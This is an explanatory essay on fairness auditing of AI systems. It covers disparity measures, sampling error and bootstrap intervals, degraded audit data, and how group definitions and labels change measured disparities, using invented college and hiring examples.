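# Whether measured disparities are intrinsic properties of AI systems

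## What does an audit measure, and what would it mean for the result to belong to the system?

A fairness audit compares how often an automated system selects, refuses or makes mistakes about people in different groups. Developers audit their own products, and journalists, academics and regulators audit other people's. The best-known audit of face analysis is probably the Gender Shades study of 2018. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) recounts that it tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall. The law now requires some audits. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) cites New York City's Local Law 144, which mandates bias audits of automated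 decision systems, and auditing requirements in European Union law. Barocas and colleagues avoid the word "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination with agreed roles, which covers procedures and documents as well as results. Many other writers use it for any comparison of this kind, whoever makes it.

Researchers disagree about what a measured disparity shows. In an invented example, a college buys software that predicts which new students will drop out within a year. The software gives each student a score of either 0.7 or 0.2 and flags everyone who scores above 0.5. The college plans to put flagged students on a reduced course load, but for the first year nobody acts on the flags. This matters because the usual definitions of disparity assume that a prediction does not alter the outcome, and a dropout warning that leads to extra help may well alter it. An auditor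 then compares 1,000 first-generation students (those whose parents don't have degrees) with 1,000 other students. Among the students who stayed at the college, the system had flagged 36% of the first-generation group and 20% of the rest.

Two people who accept these figures can draw different conclusions from them. One concludes that the system is biased against first-generation students, the other only that it gave unequal results here. The first conclusion is about the software, so anyone who believes it should expect unequal results at the next college that buys a copy. The second is about the software together with these students, this year's dropouts and this cut-off, and it implies nothing about the next college.

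Calling something "biased" means that it departs systematically from some norm, but doesn't specify which norm. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science covers "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" performance or outcomes, and notes that people also use the term as shorthand for problems at any stage from the framing of a task to its deployment. Accounts of what bias is also differ on whether a model could have it alone. "Disparity" more narrowly means a difference or ratio between two groups in some measured rate, which may or may not be unfair.

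### Model and system

"The system" can also mean more than one thing. In the college's case, the model is the trained function that turns a student's record into a score such as 0.7 or 0.2. The system is that model plus the 0.5 cut-off and the software that fetches records and displays flags. For a chatbot, the system includes the instructions the operator places before the user's question.

The terms "AI model" and "AI system" have no settled definitions. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers for definitions and kept 37, and also reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that the definitions in those documents are often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about where a model ends and a system begins. They trace much of this confusion to the OECD. Its 2019 framework treated a model as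 a representation of the system's environment, but under its 2024 memorandum the word can also mean any function from inputs to outputs. For neural networks, they propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and that a system adds further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A Chinese court had to draw this line when it convicted the developers of AlienChat, an AI chat application, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with the system's developers rather than the underlying model, because components outside the model had elicited the output.

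A disparity can likewise come from only one component of a system. Barocas and colleagues describe a test of commercial speech recognisers, which combine a model of sounds with a model of word sequences. The researchers had Black and white speakers say the same words, so they could be fairly sure that the higher error rate for Black speakers came from the model of sounds. Conversely, an auditor who tests a face-identification program only on photographs in which another program has already found a face will miss any disparity in how well that other program finds faces.

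Even settings that look purely technical, such as the numerical format a model runs in, can change an audit's result. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) had a language model with 24 billion parameters classify people in census records as employed or not. They ran it once at high numerical precision and once in FP8, a compressed eight-bit format that many operators use to save money. The high-precision run classified 45% of people as employed and the FP8 run 54%. The gap in selection rate between the sexes fell from 5.7 percentage points to 4.2, below the tolerance of 5, which turned a fail into a pass. Two facts weaken this result. FP8 also rounds the model's parameters, so the two runs did not evaluate quite the same function, and the FP8 version failed too once Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people. Changing the arithmetic alone reversed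 none of the verdicts in their planned tests. Still, an auditor who names only the model and the cut-off has not fully specified what produced the decisions.

### The measures

The table shows the common measures for the college's 2,000 students. In the first-generation group, 500 students dropped out. The system had flagged 600 students in that group, and 420 of them dropped out. In the other group, 400 students dropped out. The system had flagged 400 students there, and 280 of them dropped out.

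| Measure | Meaning | First-generation | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that drops out | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 400 of 1,000 = 40% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group that the system flags | 600 of 1,000 = 60% | 400 of 1,000 = 40% |
| True positive rate | Among those who drop out, the share flagged | 420 of 500 = 84% | 280 of 400 = 70% |
| False positive rate | Among those who stay, the share flagged | 180 of 500 = 36% | 120 of 600 = 20% |
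| Calibration at 0.7 | Among those who score 0.7, the share who drop out | 420 of 600 = 70% | 280 of 400 = 70% |

A score is calibrated if, among people who get a score of r, a share r have the outcome. The college's scores are calibrated in both groups, at 0.2 as well as at 0.7. Among the unflagged students, who scored 0.2, 80 of 400 in one group and 120 of 600 in the other dropped out, which is 20% of each.

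The false positive rate causes the most trouble, because people divide by the wrong number. The people *without* the outcome form its denominator, in this case the students who stayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* instead divides by everyone whom the algorithm predicted to have the trait. That is a different quantity, which statisticians call the false discovery rate, and the slip is not harmless. Among flagged students, 180 of 600 first-generation students and 120 of 400 others turned out to stay, or 30% in each group. With the wrong denominator, the college's disparity disappears. (The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants, turned on much the same pair of quantities.)

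The word "positive" can also mislead, because it means only that the system predicts the outcome. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, warns that the positive outcome is bad when lenders predict default and good when employers predict success. A false positive therefore means that a loan applicant is turned down but a job applicant is hired.

The same chapter explains that statistical fairness criteria are properties of a joint distribution, which describes how group, outcome and output occur together in some population. Nobody can work them out from the model's parameters alone.

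### A number with six arguments

It helps to write the disparity as a function and to list everything it depends on:

D(f, c, A, Y, P, m)

Here f is the model, c the cut-off or prompt, A the definition of the groups, Y the outcome, P the population and m the measure. For the college, with the difference in false positive rates as m, this becomes

D = Pr(flagged | stayed, first-generation) − Pr(flagged | stayed, other) = 0.36 − 0.20 = 0.16,

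where both probabilities refer to the students in P. The auditor fixes all six arguments, knowingly or not, and reports one number. Such choices, as *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) puts it, "define the claim before inference begins".

The notation makes explicit what published definitions mostly contain already. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, define the disparity for a group G as

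ε(G) = E_P[L(f(X), Y) | G] − θ_P,

which is the average of some metric L over the members of G in population P, minus a target θ_P. The target is typically the average for everyone. Ajarra and Basu use the largest gap in average output between any two groups, and remark that it "depends jointly on the model and the data distribution". If a model treats some kind of person very badly but such people are rare in the population, they will hardly move the figure.

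Changing one argument at a time, starting with m, shows how much each affects the result. The college's disparity is 16 points in false positive rates, 20 in selection rates, 14 in true positive rates and zero in calibration. If the auditor follows Cherian and Candès and compares first-generation students with all students, the 16-point gap shrinks to about 9, because the overall false positive rate is 27% (300 of the 1,100 students who stayed were flagged). Using ratios instead of differences can also change how large a disparity looks. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, error rates of 1% and 10% differ by only 9 points, but one is ten times the other.

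The cut-off c can erase a disparity or create one. The college's system would flag everyone at 0.1 and no one at 0.8, and in either case the gap in false positive rates would be zero, with the model unchanged. There is no natural default either. Zhang and Chu also tested a smaller language model, with four billion parameters, on the employment question and kept the obvious cut-off of 0.5. It selected fewer than one person in a thousand, in a sample where 45% had jobs. With a language model, c also includes the wording of the question and the answer options, since the score in that experiment came from the relative probabilities of two label words.

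Readers most easily forget the argument P, the population, because it is not part of the product. Suppose that at a second college the records of first-generation students look like everyone else's, so that 400 in each group score 0.7, and that the scores are as well calibrated as before. The model, cut-off, group definition, outcome and measure are all the same, but the disparity is zero. Weighting can also change the population while the records stay the same. In Zhang and Chu's employment audit, the high-precision run failed a test that compared error rates between the sexes, with a gap of 5.15 points against a tolerance of 5. It passed once they weighted the survey records, although no prediction changed.

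### From the number to the system

Three inferences lie between the auditor's number and the sentence "the system is biased", and readers often make them in a single step.

The smallest step is from the sample to its population. The auditor doesn't need it if the question is only how the system treated these 2,000 students, since all of them have been counted. Barocas and colleagues distinguish evaluations of this kind, which concern particular people in the past, from evaluations of what a system may do to people in general. A college that wants to know about next year's entrants is asking the general question and must treat the 2,000 as a sample. Cherian and Candès use separate symbols for the disparity in the population and its estimate from the data. Inferring the first from the second relies on the law of large numbers. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), this inference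 can work when the test data are a random sample from the population, and how large the sample must be depends on how tight an error bound the conclusion needs.

More data from the same college would reduce the uncertainty about that college, but no amount of it would support extending the result to other settings. Methodologists call this issue external validity, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as the question of whether a causal relationship holds across different persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) calls for a connection between the setting of the evaluation and the setting of use, and notes that this connection can fail if either the inputs or the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. The inputs would differ at a college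 whose first-generation students have different school records. The relation could change if a new grant kept more first-generation students enrolled, since their records could stay the same while the link between those records and dropping out weakened.

Now suppose that the auditor visits twenty colleges and finds a gap of about 16 points at each. Concluding from this pattern that the gap must come from the system itself is a different kind of inference, because the same pattern fits several descriptions. The model may penalise first-generation students. It may instead penalise students with long working hours, who at all twenty colleges happen to be mostly first-generation. Or all twenty colleges may have left the vendor's cut-off in place, and the gap would close at a different one. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces this problem to the philosopher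 Nelson Goodman, who observed that any set of past cases fits rival generalisations that disagree about the next case. Visiting more colleges of the same sort would not separate these explanations, but visiting one where most of the students with long working hours are not first-generation might.

Reynolds also warns that good evidence for each of two inferences is not yet good evidence for the chain, because the conclusion of one study may not be the starting point of the next. The two have to match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or someone has to justify the step between them. For example, one study might establish the gap in false positive rates at the first college, and another might show that selection rates are stable across twenty colleges. Even if both were sound, it would not follow that the gap in false positive rates also holds across colleges. Reynolds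 gives a real case from legal research, where vendors advertised their tools as free of invented material because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found such material in the responses to more than 17% of queries.

Anyone who traces a disparity through this chain to the system still has to say what kind of property it is. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has whatever its surroundings, so an exact copy elsewhere has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) uses mass as the standard example. If the college's software had an intrinsic bias, a copy stored on a disk and never run would have the same bias.

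A relational property is one that a thing has only in relation to something else. A suitcase's weight, for example, depends on the planet that pulls on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers the term "extrinsic", because having longer legs than arms is a relation and yet seems intrinsic to the person. A relational bias would hold between the software and a particular group, such as the students of one college, and an identical copy of the software could lack that bias at another college.

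A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, as glass tends to break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out that a thing can have a disposition without ever showing it. Software with a dispositional bias would treat the two groups unequally whenever the right conditions arose, but an auditor who never produced those conditions would not find the bias.

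## When does a disparity in a sample show a disparity in the population?

Inferring a population's disparity from a sample's has the most settled mathematics of any inference in an audit, but auditors still make mistakes when they do it. Suppose the college treats its 2,000 students as a random sample of the students it might admit in future years. The measured gap in false positive rates was 16 percentage points. Another 2,000 students from the same population would give a somewhat different gap, so the auditor needs to estimate how much the gap varies between samples.

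If two groups have true rates p₁ and p₂, and the auditor samples n₁ and n₂ people from them, the gap has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ].

Nobody knows the true rates, so auditors put in the measured ones. Only students who stayed count towards a false positive rate, which leaves 500 first-generation students and 600 others:

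SE = √(0.36 × 0.64/500 + 0.20 × 0.80/600) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the measured gap, here from roughly 11 to 21 points. The 95% means that if many auditors each drew a fresh sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true gap. Zero lies far outside the college's interval, so chance in sampling is a poor explanation for the 16-point gap.

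When one group is small, it accounts for most of the standard error. If only 25 of the first-generation students had stayed, the same two rates would give a standard error of 9.7 points and an interval from −3 to 35. Testing 60,000 of the other students instead of 600 would reduce the standard error only to 9.6.

It is also easy to overestimate n. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) points out that the sample size that matters for a true positive rate is the number of people with the outcome in the smaller group. A hospital may test a sepsis alarm on 1,000 patients from a minority, but if 2% of them have sepsis, the true positive rate rests on 20 people. Some groups are too small for even the most extreme result to be conclusive, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives a way to calculate that limit. The college's system, for example, flags half of all students,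 so it would flag all four members of a randomly chosen group of four about one time in sixteen, which is more often than the 5% that statisticians usually tolerate.

### Why chance inflates an absolute gap

Auditors often report the size of a gap without its direction. This makes the measured gap too large on average, and the error is largest when the true gap is zero.

If two groups both have a true rate of 0.5 and their samples contain 500 and 2,000 people, the measured rates have variances of 0.5 × 0.5/500 = 0.0005 and 0.5 × 0.5/2,000 = 0.000125. Variances of independent quantities add, so the difference between the measured rates has a variance of 0.000625 and a standard deviation of 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The difference averages zero over repeated samples, because the smaller group's measured rate is higher as often as it is lower.

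Once the auditor takes absolute values, positive and negative gaps no longer cancel, because a gap of −3 points becomes +3 and adds to the average. With samples of this size, the difference closely follows a bell curve around zero, and the average distance from the centre of a bell curve is √(2/π), about 0.8, times its standard deviation. The expected absolute gap is therefore 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 points, although the true gap is zero. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Aaron Ceross and Tingting Zhu calculated the figure exactly, by summing over every possible pair of counts, and got 1.99 points. The table gives their expected gaps for three sample sizes, with one group's true rate fixed at 0.5.

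| Smaller sample | Larger sample | Expected gap if the true gap is 0 | Expected gap if the true gap is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 8.9 points | 9.8 points |
| 100 | 400 | 4.5 points | 6.1 points |
| 500 | 2,000 | 2.0 points | 5.0 points |

The inflation nearly vanishes when the true gap is large compared with the standard error, because few samples then show a gap in the opposite direction. The college's gap is about six standard errors, so it is barely inflated. At the smallest sample size in the table, however, a system with no disparity and one with a disparity of 5 points give nearly the same result on average.

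### Did an update reduce the disparity?

The inflation is a bigger problem when an auditor subtracts one absolute gap from another. A company that retrains a model may want to claim that the new version treats groups more equally than the old one. Ceross and Zhu simulated audits of such claims. In each of ten reporting periods, the auditor ran the updated model and the frozen original on the same fresh cases, subtracted the original's absolute gap from the updated model's, and averaged the ten differences.

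Suppose the original model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of 5 points, with the largest samples in the table. On average, the measured gap is 1.99 points too high for the original but only 0.04 points too high for the update. The auditor therefore subtracts too much and should expect to report an increase of about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten periods cuts the random scatter to about a third but does not reduce this error. In 2,000 simulated audits, the most common kind of interval contained the true change only 12% of the time. But an interval can exclude 5 and still lie wholly above zero, so 58% of the audits correctly concluded that the disparity had grown, and none reached a wrong conclusion.

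Their main experiment compared two ways of making an interval. Both use the bootstrap, in which the auditor draws new samples from the audit data, with replacement, and recalculates the result for each one. A percentile interval runs between the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of these results. A basic interval reflects that range about the original estimate. If the estimate is D and the percentile interval runs from L to U, the basic interval runs from 2D − U to 2D − L, so the two always have the same width.

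Ceross and Zhu took twenty simulated histories of model updates and audited each 100 times, with 1,250 cases per period. An audit counted as conclusive if its whole interval lay below −0.5 points (a reduction), above +0.5 (an increase) or between the two (no change that matters). These are the results for true positive rates:

| | Percentile | Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true change | 92.20% | 84.55% |
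| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive audits | 1,919 | 1,581 |

The percentile and basic intervals used the same data, estimates and bootstrap draws. An auditor who switched to basic intervals would settle far more cases, but the share of wrong answers among the settled ones would rise from 4% to 10%. Of the 43 wrong conclusions, 13 were reductions that had not happened. In one audit that Ceross and Zhu chose to illustrate the problem, the disparity had grown by 2.1 points and the estimate was −1.9. The percentile interval ran from −3.2 to 1.6, which left the case unsettled. The basic interval ran from −5.4 to −0.6, which only just counts as a reduction. A recalculation with five million draws left the upper endpoint too close to −0.5 to call.

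This is one selected setting, with simulated data and simple models. Elsewhere in the study, the basic interval sometimes contained the true change more often than the percentile interval did, so percentile intervals are not always safer. A third method combines cautious intervals for each separate rate. Its intervals are guaranteed to contain the true change at least 95% of the time, but at this sample size they were too wide to settle any audit of a changed model.

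### Many groups at once

Audits that cross race with sex and age soon have dozens of groups, and then someone has to summarise the differences in one number, such as the distance between the best-treated and worst-treated group. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such summaries, several of them built into widely used software, and found that all six overstate the disparity. For the variance between K groups they could write down the error exactly:

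expected measured variance = true variance + average of the K squared standard errors.

The added term comes from sampling alone, and it is large when groups are small. In one of their simulations, 5,000 people fall into 100 groups of 50, and the model is right 80% of the time in every group. Each group's measured accuracy then has a standard error of 5.7 points. With 100 groups, the best and worst will typically lie about five standard errors apart, so an auditor should expect to measure a gap of nearly 30 points even though the true gap is zero. Sampling error also distorts comparisons between attributes. If an auditor splits the same people into 15 equal-sized age groups and then into 40 equal-sized language groups, the model will tend to look more unequal by language even when the true variation is the same.

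An auditor can subtract the added term, a correction statisticians have known since the 1950s. But bootstrapping the corrected figure brings the problem back, because resampling adds more sampling noise. In the simulations with no true disparity, none of the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value of zero, with or without the correction. After a second correction for the resampling, more than 99% did. Lum and colleagues then computed both kinds of interval for a model that predicts high incomes from 1994 US census data. The uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity in true positive rates by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The oldest age group made up just 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. Excluding such small groups would make the statistics easier, but it would also leave out some of the people a fairness audit is meant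 to protect.

### Flagging a disparity and certifying its absence

A summary statistic across groups doesn't show which groups the system treats worse. Testing each group separately does, but every added test makes a false alarm more likely. If no disparity exists and an auditor runs fifty independent tests, one per group, at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 92%.

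Cherian and Candès distinguish between flagging a group, which means reporting that its disparity exceeds some tolerance, and certifying it, which means reporting that the disparity stays within that tolerance. When flagging, they limit the expected share of flags that are false, for example to 10%. They regard a false certificate as worse than a false flag, so when certifying, they limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate.

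Their bounds for certification again use the bootstrap. The auditor resamples the whole data set, measures every group again and records the largest error in any group, then repeats this several hundred times. The 95th percentile of these largest errors sets the safety margin. Because the margin is based on the worst group in each round, the bounds hold for all groups together. The auditor has to scale each group's error by the group's size, because otherwise the smallest groups, whose errors vary most, would dominate the result.

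The flagging method searched COMPAS records of 6,781 defendants, grouped into several dozen combinations of race, sex and age, for groups with false positive rates more than 5 points above average. It flagged almost every group aged under 25. The best-known finding about COMPAS concerns race, but this result suggests that young defendants also face a high rate of false positives. The certification method showed, with 90% confidence, that Black defendants whom COMPAS rated high-risk were at least 1.87 points more likely to reoffend than white defendants with that rating. This supports the developer's claim that a high-risk rating was no less accurate for Black defendants overall.

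Certification needs a lot of data. In one of Cherian and Candès's simulations, with a 10% limit on the chance of any false certificate, the method certified only about 15% of qualifying groups with 100 observations and about 71% with 1,600. The guarantees also hold only approximately in small samples. In another simulation with the same limit, the error rate was 14.5% with 100 observations and 17% with 400, and fell below 10% only with 1,600.

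The same asymmetry appears with two groups. Suppose the college had measured no gap, with 27% of students flagged in each group. The 95% interval for the gap would run from about −5.3 to 5.3 points, so an auditor who required the whole interval to fall within a tolerance of 5 points still couldn't certify the system. Failing to find a disparity is weak evidence that none exists. Roy and colleagues list three explanations for a clean audit, all of which produce the same printed result: there is no disparity, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small.

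A pass-or-fail verdict alone does not show the sampling uncertainty behind it. Zhang and Chu ran fixed models in different numerical formats and found that some verdicts flipped. In every such case, the sampling interval already contained the pass mark, so the sample could not settle whether the model passed even before the format changed.

### The data an auditor receives

The formulas so far assume that the auditor holds accurate records of a random sample. Outside auditors rarely choose their data, and the organisation under audit may send a small extract, leave out columns or supply artificial records to protect privacy. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated such audits with data on 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and 221,702 people in New York. A model predicted whether the parolees would reoffend and whether the New Yorkers had public health insurance.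 The researchers measured racial gaps before and after degrading the data in five ways.

In simulations where the true gap in how often the model predicted reoffending was 7 points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, showed a gap in the opposite direction. The standard-error formula predicts only around 1% and 5%. The simulations also retrained the model on 100 different splits of the data and resampled each audit set, which adds variation that an audit of one fixed model wouldn't have.

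More data reduces that kind of error, but it doesn't correct faulty records. When Zaccour and colleagues removed entries for the model's five most important features from the disadvantaged group's records only, the audit exaggerated disparities that were close to zero and understated large ones. With 1% of these entries missing, on average only 72% of the estimates fell within the range that good data had given. Removing two or three whole columns, even minor ones, before running the model on the records was also enough to make the insurance audit unreliable. Where the disparity was large, missing columns pulled the estimate towards zero.

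Synthetic data, which software generates by imitating the statistical patterns of real records, did worst. One of the four generators, PrivBayes, made the model look fair whether or not it was, and the other three understated the disparity. An auditor who bootstrapped such data could get a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value, because resampling can't restore a pattern the generator lost.

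Plain counts of right and wrong predictions for each group gave much more reliable estimates, even after the researchers added random noise to protect privacy. With more than 5,000 people, the estimates stayed reliable under quite strong privacy protection. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only counts of this kind when it investigated a Dutch algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud in 2021, but they still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

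Zaccour and colleagues tested only yes-or-no predictions, compared only two groups at a time, and created their large disparities by reassigning people's race in the data. They estimate that an auditor needs at least several hundred people per group, even when the data are good.

### What a sound interval covers

With accurate records, a suitable method and a random sample, an interval supports a claim about the population that the sample came from. (If the sample wasn't random, the interval describes whatever population would yield such a sample, which may not be the one the auditor had in mind.)

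Even a small change in the population can reverse a finding about disparity. Ceross and Zhu compared updated and frozen models that predicted employment from census records in 29 US states. When each record counted once, updating narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points on average. When the same predictions were weighted by the number of residents each record represented, updating widened the gap by 0.53 points.

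Cherian and Candès can extend their bounds to some other populations if the auditor can describe them as reweighted versions of the audited one, for example with more older students and fewer younger ones. This doesn't cover kinds of people the auditor never sampled. The college's interval of 11 to 21 points applies to future students who resemble this year's, but it doesn't give a range for the next college that buys the software.

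## How much does the result depend on how groups are defined?

Even an auditor with complete and accurate records of every decision has to choose which people to compare. Suppose a firm uses a screening program to pick interviewees from 1,500 job applicants. The program selects 400 of 1,000 white applicants, 90 of 300 Black applicants and 90 of 200 Asian applicants, which gives selection rates of 40%, 30% and 45%. Employment auditors often report a selection ratio, meaning one group's selection rate divided by another's. The same 580 selections give at least three:

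| Comparison | Selection rates | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian applicants together, against white applicants | 36% and 40% | 0.90 |
| Black applicants against white applicants | 30% and 40% | 0.75 |
| Black applicants against the group with the highest rate | 30% and 45% | 0.67 |

In the United States, such ratios are usually judged by the four-fifths rule of thumb. Under 1978 federal guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The firm would meet that threshold if it pooled Black and Asian applicants, but not if it considered Black applicants alone. The choice of reference group can also change the result. If the program had selected 99 Black applicants, their ratio would have been 0.83 against white applicants and 0.73 against Asian applicants.

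The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles discrimination at work, has moved to rescind its part of these guidelines. According to the National Law Review, its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though other agencies could go on applying the guidelines. New York City's bias audits also use selection ratios. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) notes that the city requires these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, along with a count of people whose category is unknown. The city's rules let auditors leave out any category below 2% of the data. In the firm's case that would be fewer than 30 people, so if 20 Native Americans had also applied and the program had rejected them all, the published audit could omit them.

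A pooled ratio also depends on how many people from each group are in the pool. With 100 Black and 400 Asian applicants and the same selection rates as before, the pooled rate would be 42% and the ratio 1.05, although the rate for Black applicants would still be 30%. Splitting a group can matter just as much. If the 200 Asian applicants came from two communities of 100, and the program selected 60 from one and 30 from the other, the highest rate would be 60% and the ratio for Black applicants would fall to 0.50. Half of the Asian applicants, who as a single group had the highest rate, would have the same 30% rate as Black applicants.

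If the auditor treats the applicants as a sample, the ratio of 0.67 may also be partly due to chance. The standard error of the Asian rate is 3.5 points, so the true rate could easily be 40%.

### Assigning people to groups

The example treated each applicant's race as known, but in practice someone has to record or guess it. Barocas and colleagues discuss official documents, people's own answers and visible traits as sources, and these can conflict for the same person. A passport may list the sex that officials recorded at birth even though its holder identifies differently. Asking people avoids that problem, but many won't answer, and some don't want the information stored in a database at all.

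Gender Shades grouped people by skin type instead of race. Women with darker skin made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two standard photograph collections, so the researchers gathered new pictures of parliamentarians from three African and three Nordic countries. Skin type is a sensible choice for testing software that reads images, but people of any one race have a wide range of skin tones, so an error rate for darker skin is not an error rate for Black people. The auditor also has to decide which skin types count as darker.

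Companies often have to make do without any of these sources. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.*, report that only about 6% of LinkedIn's American members have told the company their race or ethnicity. Those members chose to answer, so they may differ from the rest. For everyone else LinkedIn estimates probabilities from surname and postcode, with a method that health researchers developed and fair-lending auditors also use. For a person with surname s in postcode g, the probability of belonging to racial group r is

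Pr(r | s, g) = Pr(r | s) × Pr(g | r) / (the sum of the same product over all groups).

The first factor is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and the second is the share of the group's members who live in that postcode. Both come from the census. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a postcode is home to 3 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 10,000 of its white residents. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.00015 for Black and 0.00005 for white, so a person with that surname in that postcode has a 75% probability of being Black.

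The formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated within a racial group, which is often false. Asian Americans named Kim, for example, are more likely to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown than Asian Americans in general. Badrinarayanan and colleagues also cite evidence that the method works less well for younger people, possibly because the census tables are old.

### What wrong labels do to the estimate

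Assigning people to the wrong group can make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is. The table shows two invented examples in which some of the firm's Black and white applicants are relabeled but every decision stays the same.

| Labels | Recorded as Black | Recorded as white | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 90 of 300 selected (30%) | 400 of 1,000 selected (40%) | 0.75 |
| Errors unrelated to selection | 112 of 340 (33%) | 378 of 960 (39%) | 0.84 |
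| Errors related to selection | 60 of 240 (25%) | 430 of 1,060 (41%) | 0.62 |

In the middle row, the records list 20% of Black applicants as white and 10% of white applicants as Black, whether or not the program selected them. This mixing brings the two recorded selection rates closer together, and the firm's ratio rises above the four-fifths mark. In the bottom row, the records list 60 Black applicants as white because they live in mostly white areas. If those areas have better-funded schools, the program may select these applicants more often than other Black applicants, here 30 of the 60. Listing them as white lowers the Black group's recorded rate and makes the disparity look worse than it is.

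LinkedIn splits each member across categories by probability, so someone with a 75% probability of being Black counts as three-quarters of a Black member and a quarter of a white one. This avoids outright mislabelling, but it can still hide a disparity. Suppose 300 Black and 100 white applicants share a surname and a postcode, and the program selects 30% of the Black applicants and 40% of the white ones, or 130 of the 400. The weighted count gives both groups a selection rate of 32.5%, because nothing in the data separates them.

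An auditor can also work out every answer that the available data allow, rather than guess at one. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity, while the census records occupation together with ethnicity. Many combined tables of savings, occupation and ethnicity fit both sources, and each implies its own selection ratio. In 25,000 simulated cases with three yes-or-no variables, the range of possible ratios always contained the true one. The average of the range had a mean error of only −0.01 across all cases, but the errors had a spread of 0.41, about twice the distance between perfect equality and the four-fifths mark, so a single audit that reported only the average could be far off.

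Missing labels may also change what an organisation does about a disparity. Tomar simulated audits that compared five ways of building a model and recommended one, using census data from all fifty states and four prediction tasks. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with every label present and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. The reruns also drew different people from the data, so part of that instability comes from sampling. When the simulated organisation had no labels, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons, but three of the five methods then produced identical models and an alphabetical tie-break chose among them. Counting identical models as one reduced the rate to 43.7%.

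Tomar hid the labels only from the methods meant to reduce disparities, and always used complete labels to measure the results. The simulations suggest that missing labels affect the choice of remedy less than an ordinary rerun does. They don't show how far off a measured gap would be if the labels used to measure it were missing too.

### Combinations of attributes

Correct labels for race and for sex can still hide a disparity if the auditor looks at them one at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989 in work on Black women, whose experiences can differ from those of women in general and of Black people in general. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an extreme example, in which a system selects Black men and white women and nobody else. If the four combinations are equally common, the selection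 rates are:

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate audits by race and by sex can both find perfect equality even when results differ between combinations of the two, such as Black women and white women. Kearns and colleagues found milder versions of this pattern when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up found that common methods for making models fairer often equalised results on single attributes but left substantial gaps between combinations of attributes.

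Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since 18 yes-or-no attributes define 262,144 groups if each group can require any subset of them. An auditor also cannot demand equal error rates for every conceivable group, because the people a system got wrong are themselves a group, with an error rate of 100%. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the search to groups that a fairly simple rule about protected attributes can describe. They also multiply each group's gap by its share of the population before comparing the result with a tolerance. In the example, each combination is a quarter of the population and its rate is 50 points from the average, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A group with the same gap but only 1% of the population would score 0.005, so a system could pass despite a large gap for a small group.

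To search for the worst-treated group without listing every group, the auditor trains a second model to predict the system's decisions from protected attributes alone. If a rule such as "Black and male, or white and female" predicts them better than guessing, the people it describes have an unusual selection rate. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is as hard as a learning problem for which no fast method is likely to work in every case. Ordinary learning methods often succeed anyway, though they can miss a badly treated group.

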